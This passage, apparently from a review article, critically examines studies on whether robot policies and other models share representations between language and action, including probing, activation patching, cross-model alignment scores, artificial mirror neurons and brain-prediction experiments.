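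The higher success rate doesn't show that the policy understood verbs better. All four test tasks involved placing or stacking an object, so a policy could do well without distinguishing a push from a flip. A probe provides some evidence of better understanding, because it could identify the verb more accurately from the vectors the policy had learned for SALT tokens than from those for the other tokens. But the probe learned from movements, so it doesn't show whether the movements share a direction with the word "push".

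To test whether a model represents an action similarly when reading about it and performing it, researchers would train a probe on instructions and apply it while the model outputs action tokens. But if the instruction says "push", attention can copy information about the word into the activations for the movement, and the probe would succeed even if the movement had no representation of its own. Instructions like "lever vertical to front" would help, because they request the act without naming it.

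### Do robots use their instructions?

A robot may also do the right thing without using the instruction. If closing a drawer is the only sensible action in a scene, the camera image is enough. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, a review of 105 papers on robots and other embodied agents that use language. A system that succeeds more often may have better vision or more training data, so success alone is weak evidence of what language contributed. However, the reviewers counted 97 papers in which researchers intervened on the language component and reported an effect on behaviour, and 85 that included a comparison that ruled out the main alternative explanation.

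Wulff and Cangelosi tested this by changing the instructions for 10,000 moments in recordings of simulated tasks. They then copied activations from a run with the original instruction into one with the altered instruction, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the predicted movement. For most layers they estimated this effect using *attribution patching*, which takes less computation and multiplies the difference in activations by the gradient. The table gives the results for GR00T.

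| Change to the instruction | Effect on the predicted movement |
|---|---|
| A synonym | Small |
| A more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple" | Small |
| An object that isn't in the scene | About the same as a synonym |
| The opposite direction, such as "right" for "left" | Largest in the early layers |
| No instruction | Largest in the late layers |

The third row is the best evidence that the model often relies on its visual input. Asking for an object that isn't there makes the task impossible, but it affected GR00T about as little as substituting a harmless synonym did.

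The strong reaction to directions is harder to interpret, because the researchers compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right plate, the robot's movement will differ from the demonstration whether it follows the new instruction or makes an error. The results therefore show that direction words influence the movement, but not that the model interprets them correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge this and suggest letting the robot finish the task to see which plate it goes to.

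Direction words also strongly affected GR00T's movements but barely changed its centred kernel alignment, so activations can have a high similarity score and still differ in ways that matter for what the robot does. In π0.5, the low-compute estimate of the effect of copying activations was almost uncorrelated with the measured effect (0.09, compared with 0.95 in GR00T), and for direction words the two had opposite signs. We should therefore be cautious about the claim that π0.5 reacts more to verbs than to nouns. The paper is also inconsistent about empty instructions, which are reported to visibly change π0.5's activations in the results but to leave them stable in the discussion.

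Wulff and Cangelosi compare their findings with those of Bryce Grant, Xijia Zhao and Peng Wang, who examined five vision-language-action models earlier in 2026. Grant and colleagues found that policies fine-tuned for particular tasks rely almost entirely on vision. When the instruction was empty, inserting visual activations restored nearly identical behaviour. This result is stronger if those activations were computed without access to an instruction, since attention could otherwise have mixed the instruction's words into them.

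The two studies are compatible, because a model can react to a misleading instruction even if it doesn't need a correct one. But both used fairly predictable tasks, and Wulff and Cangelosi point out that tests with fixed scenes and short, formulaic instructions may understate how much these models use language. A study of overlap should include scenes in which the robot could either push or lift the same can, so that only the instruction determines what it does.

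Steering would test the link more directly. Researchers could subtract a model's activations for "slowly" from its activations for "fast" in ordinary sentences, add the difference to its activations while it controls a robot arm, and measure the arm's speed. If the arm sped up, but didn't when they added random directions instead, the model would be using something it learned from words to control movement. COAST, a steering method that Wulff and Cangelosi discuss, improves robot policies with patterns taken from successful and failed attempts. It shows that policies contain useful information they don't normally use, but not that words and movements are linked, because the patterns don't come from words.

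### Similar maps in separate models

In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) compared models that had learned from different kinds of data, rather than looking inside individual robot policies like the studies above. They trained agents in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, to follow 108 instructions, such as "pick up the red ball", that combine six verb phrases, six colours and three objects. The agents learned by copying demonstrations. Their word vectors started out with no information about meaning, so whatever the agents learned about words came from training to follow the instructions.

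Each trained agent turned an instruction into a vector of 128 numbers. Milano and Nolfi found the $k$ most similar instructions to each one according to the agent, $M_k$, and according to a language model, $N_k$, and measured the overlap:

$$P@k = \frac{|M_k \cap N_k|}{k}$$

For the 15 nearest instructions, the average overlap was 0.68–0.70 with the text-based language models Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. (These values are from the paper's table; its text gives 0.70–0.73.) The overlap was 0.66 with BLIP, which learned from images and captions, but only 0.35 with BERT, an older language model, and 0.31 with CLIP, another model of images and text. It was 0.13 for random vectors and 0.83–0.93 among Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek.

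The scores for smaller values of $k$ suggest that this seemingly strong agreement between text and action is rather coarse. The last column of the table shows the expected overlap, $k/21$, for two models that agree on which 21 instructions are closest to a given one but order them independently.

| $k$ | Agent and Llama | Random vectors | Same group of 21, unrelated order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
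| 5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The agent and Llama match very closely, but this may be mainly because both put sentences that share a word near each other. Every instruction shares its verb phrase with 17 others and its colour with 17 others. BERT and CLIP received the same words and scored much lower, so shared words don't produce such a close match in every model. It would still be useful to know how well the agent's vectors agree with a simple count of shared words.

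The vectors also represent instructions, not movements, because the agent computes them before it combines the instruction with what it sees. They are the same wherever the ball is. The study therefore compares two ways of representing a described action, one of which developed because it was useful for performing actions.

Even perfect agreement between two models would be weaker evidence than a shared state inside one model. Two maps of a city can have the same geometry, but if one has north at the top and the other has east, coordinates from one will point to the wrong places on the other. In a single model, the same later layers process the activations in both conditions, so researchers can take a direction from a description and test whether it changes an action. They can't run that test between two models without a way to translate one model's activations into the other's. When Milano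 and Nolfi rotated the agent's vectors to fit the language models' as closely as possible, a mismatch of 0.75–0.80 remained, where unrelated vectors would score about 1.

### Artificial mirror neurons

In *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) linked representations of observed and performed actions. They used ViCLIP, a model that matches videos to text, and ARP, a policy that controls a simulated robot arm. Without changing either model, they trained two linear maps that brought the two models' activations for the same task into a common space. Using these maps on new examples, they matched a video to the corresponding execution of a task, or the reverse, more than 60% of the time.

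Zhu and colleagues compare this with mirror neurons. However, they paired watched and performed actions that had the same instruction, such as "take the steak off the grill". ARP received that instruction as an input, and ViCLIP had learned to match videos with such instructions. The maps may therefore reflect only information about the instruction in both models, not a shared representation of the movement.

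They then trained the two models together and rewarded them for producing similar activations for the same instruction. ViCLIP's accuracy at recognising tasks rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, and ARP's success rate rose from 85.3% to 88.8%. The size of ARP's gain depended on the settings, with success ranging from 85.6% to 88.8% across nine versions of the method. Pairing a video with the execution of exactly the same movement worked no better than pairing it with any execution of the same instruction. This again suggests that the benefit comes from a shared representation of the goal.

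Developers could try the same with a language model by training its activations for deleting a file to resemble those for reading about a deletion. If its reports about files then became more accurate, shared representations would be useful for describing actions. But this would only show what training can produce, and ordinary language models might still represent doing something and reading about it differently.

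In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for mirror neurons that develop without any such reward. Wyrick trained tiny networks, with one to three hidden layers of 5–50 neurons, to choose the best move for Frog in a game with another character, Toad. The networks learn from lists of 100 numbers that describe the state of the game, and they aren't language models. Either character can run out of energy, which Wyrick calls distress, and the other can help.

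A neuron counted as mirror-like if it became more active both when Frog was in distress and when Toad was. Its score was the smaller of the two increases:

$$\text{score}_n = \min(\Delta_{\text{Frog}}, \Delta_{\text{Toad}})$$

In one network, four of the 17 neurons in the first layer fitted this description. One of them had an average activation of 0.003 when neither character was in distress, about 0.05 when only Frog was, about 0.04 when only Toad was, and 0.13 when both were.

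The simplest explanation is that the game's list shows either character in distress as a 9, although it shows a hopping Frog as a 4 and a hopping Toad as a 5. A neuron that responds to any 9 would look like a mirror neuron without representing anything about self and other. It would also respond most strongly to two 9s. Wyrick chose the shared symbol to make the characters harder to tell apart, but it also makes the result hard to interpret. Using 8 for one character's distress and 9 for the other's would show whether the network learns the similarity without a shared symbol.

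The networks' behaviour also gives little support to the idea that these neurons produce empathy. The second-layer neuron that relied most on their signals made Frog leap ahead, which Wyrick interprets as self-preservation. Neurons that responded mainly to Toad's distress led most directly to helping, although another route combined both kinds of signal. The average mirror score peaked early in training and then fell as the network improved, so playing well didn't depend on keeping it high.

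The experiment doesn't compare observed and performed actions, because distress is a state, not an action. Its main lesson for language models is that a shared symbol can be mistaken for a shared representation. The word "delete", for example, could cause this mistake if it appeared in both a story and a tool call.

### Predicting what players do

Training on actions might make a model's representations better at predicting what people do if it changes them substantially. Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, using recordings of 32 people playing simple video games in a brain scanner. They showed frames from these games to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, and UI-TARS, a similar model further trained on about 50 billion tokens of interaction with screens and games.

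A linear classifier then predicted each player's actions from the models' activations. Its balanced accuracy, which gives every action equal weight, was 0.362 for the action-trained model and 0.342 for the vision-language model. Both did better than guessing, but the difference between them is too small to be reliable evidence that action training helps. UI-TARS is also based on the older Qwen2-VL, so even a larger difference might have had another cause. The frames came from the players' own games, so the classifier may simply have detected which way a character was moving.

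The two models predicted brain activity about equally well. When the prompts mentioned the task, their predictions had average correlations of 0.047 and 0.045 with the recordings. A difference appeared only when Oota and colleagues calculated how much each of two prompts added to the predictions beyond what the other contributed. One prompt asked for a move and then a brief justification, and the other asked for an analysis of the scene before the move.

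| Model | Only from the action prompt | Only from the reasoning prompt | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12% | 10% | 78% |
| UI-TARS | 26% | −8% | 82% |

The negative value means that adding activations from the reasoning prompt made UI-TARS's predictions slightly worse on new data. Oota and colleagues conclude that action training reorganises a model's representations in a way that can't be seen from overall accuracy. A second pair of models showed a similar pattern, which supports the finding. In every model, however, most of what the activations predicted was common to both prompts.

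Neither prompt led to a performed action. The models saw frames from somebody else's game and recommended moves that were never carried out, so the study compares two ways of thinking about what to do. To include performed actions, researchers could let UI-TARS play the games and later show it the same frames and its own earlier moves as a recording. Only the prompt would then indicate whether the model's next key press would have any effect.
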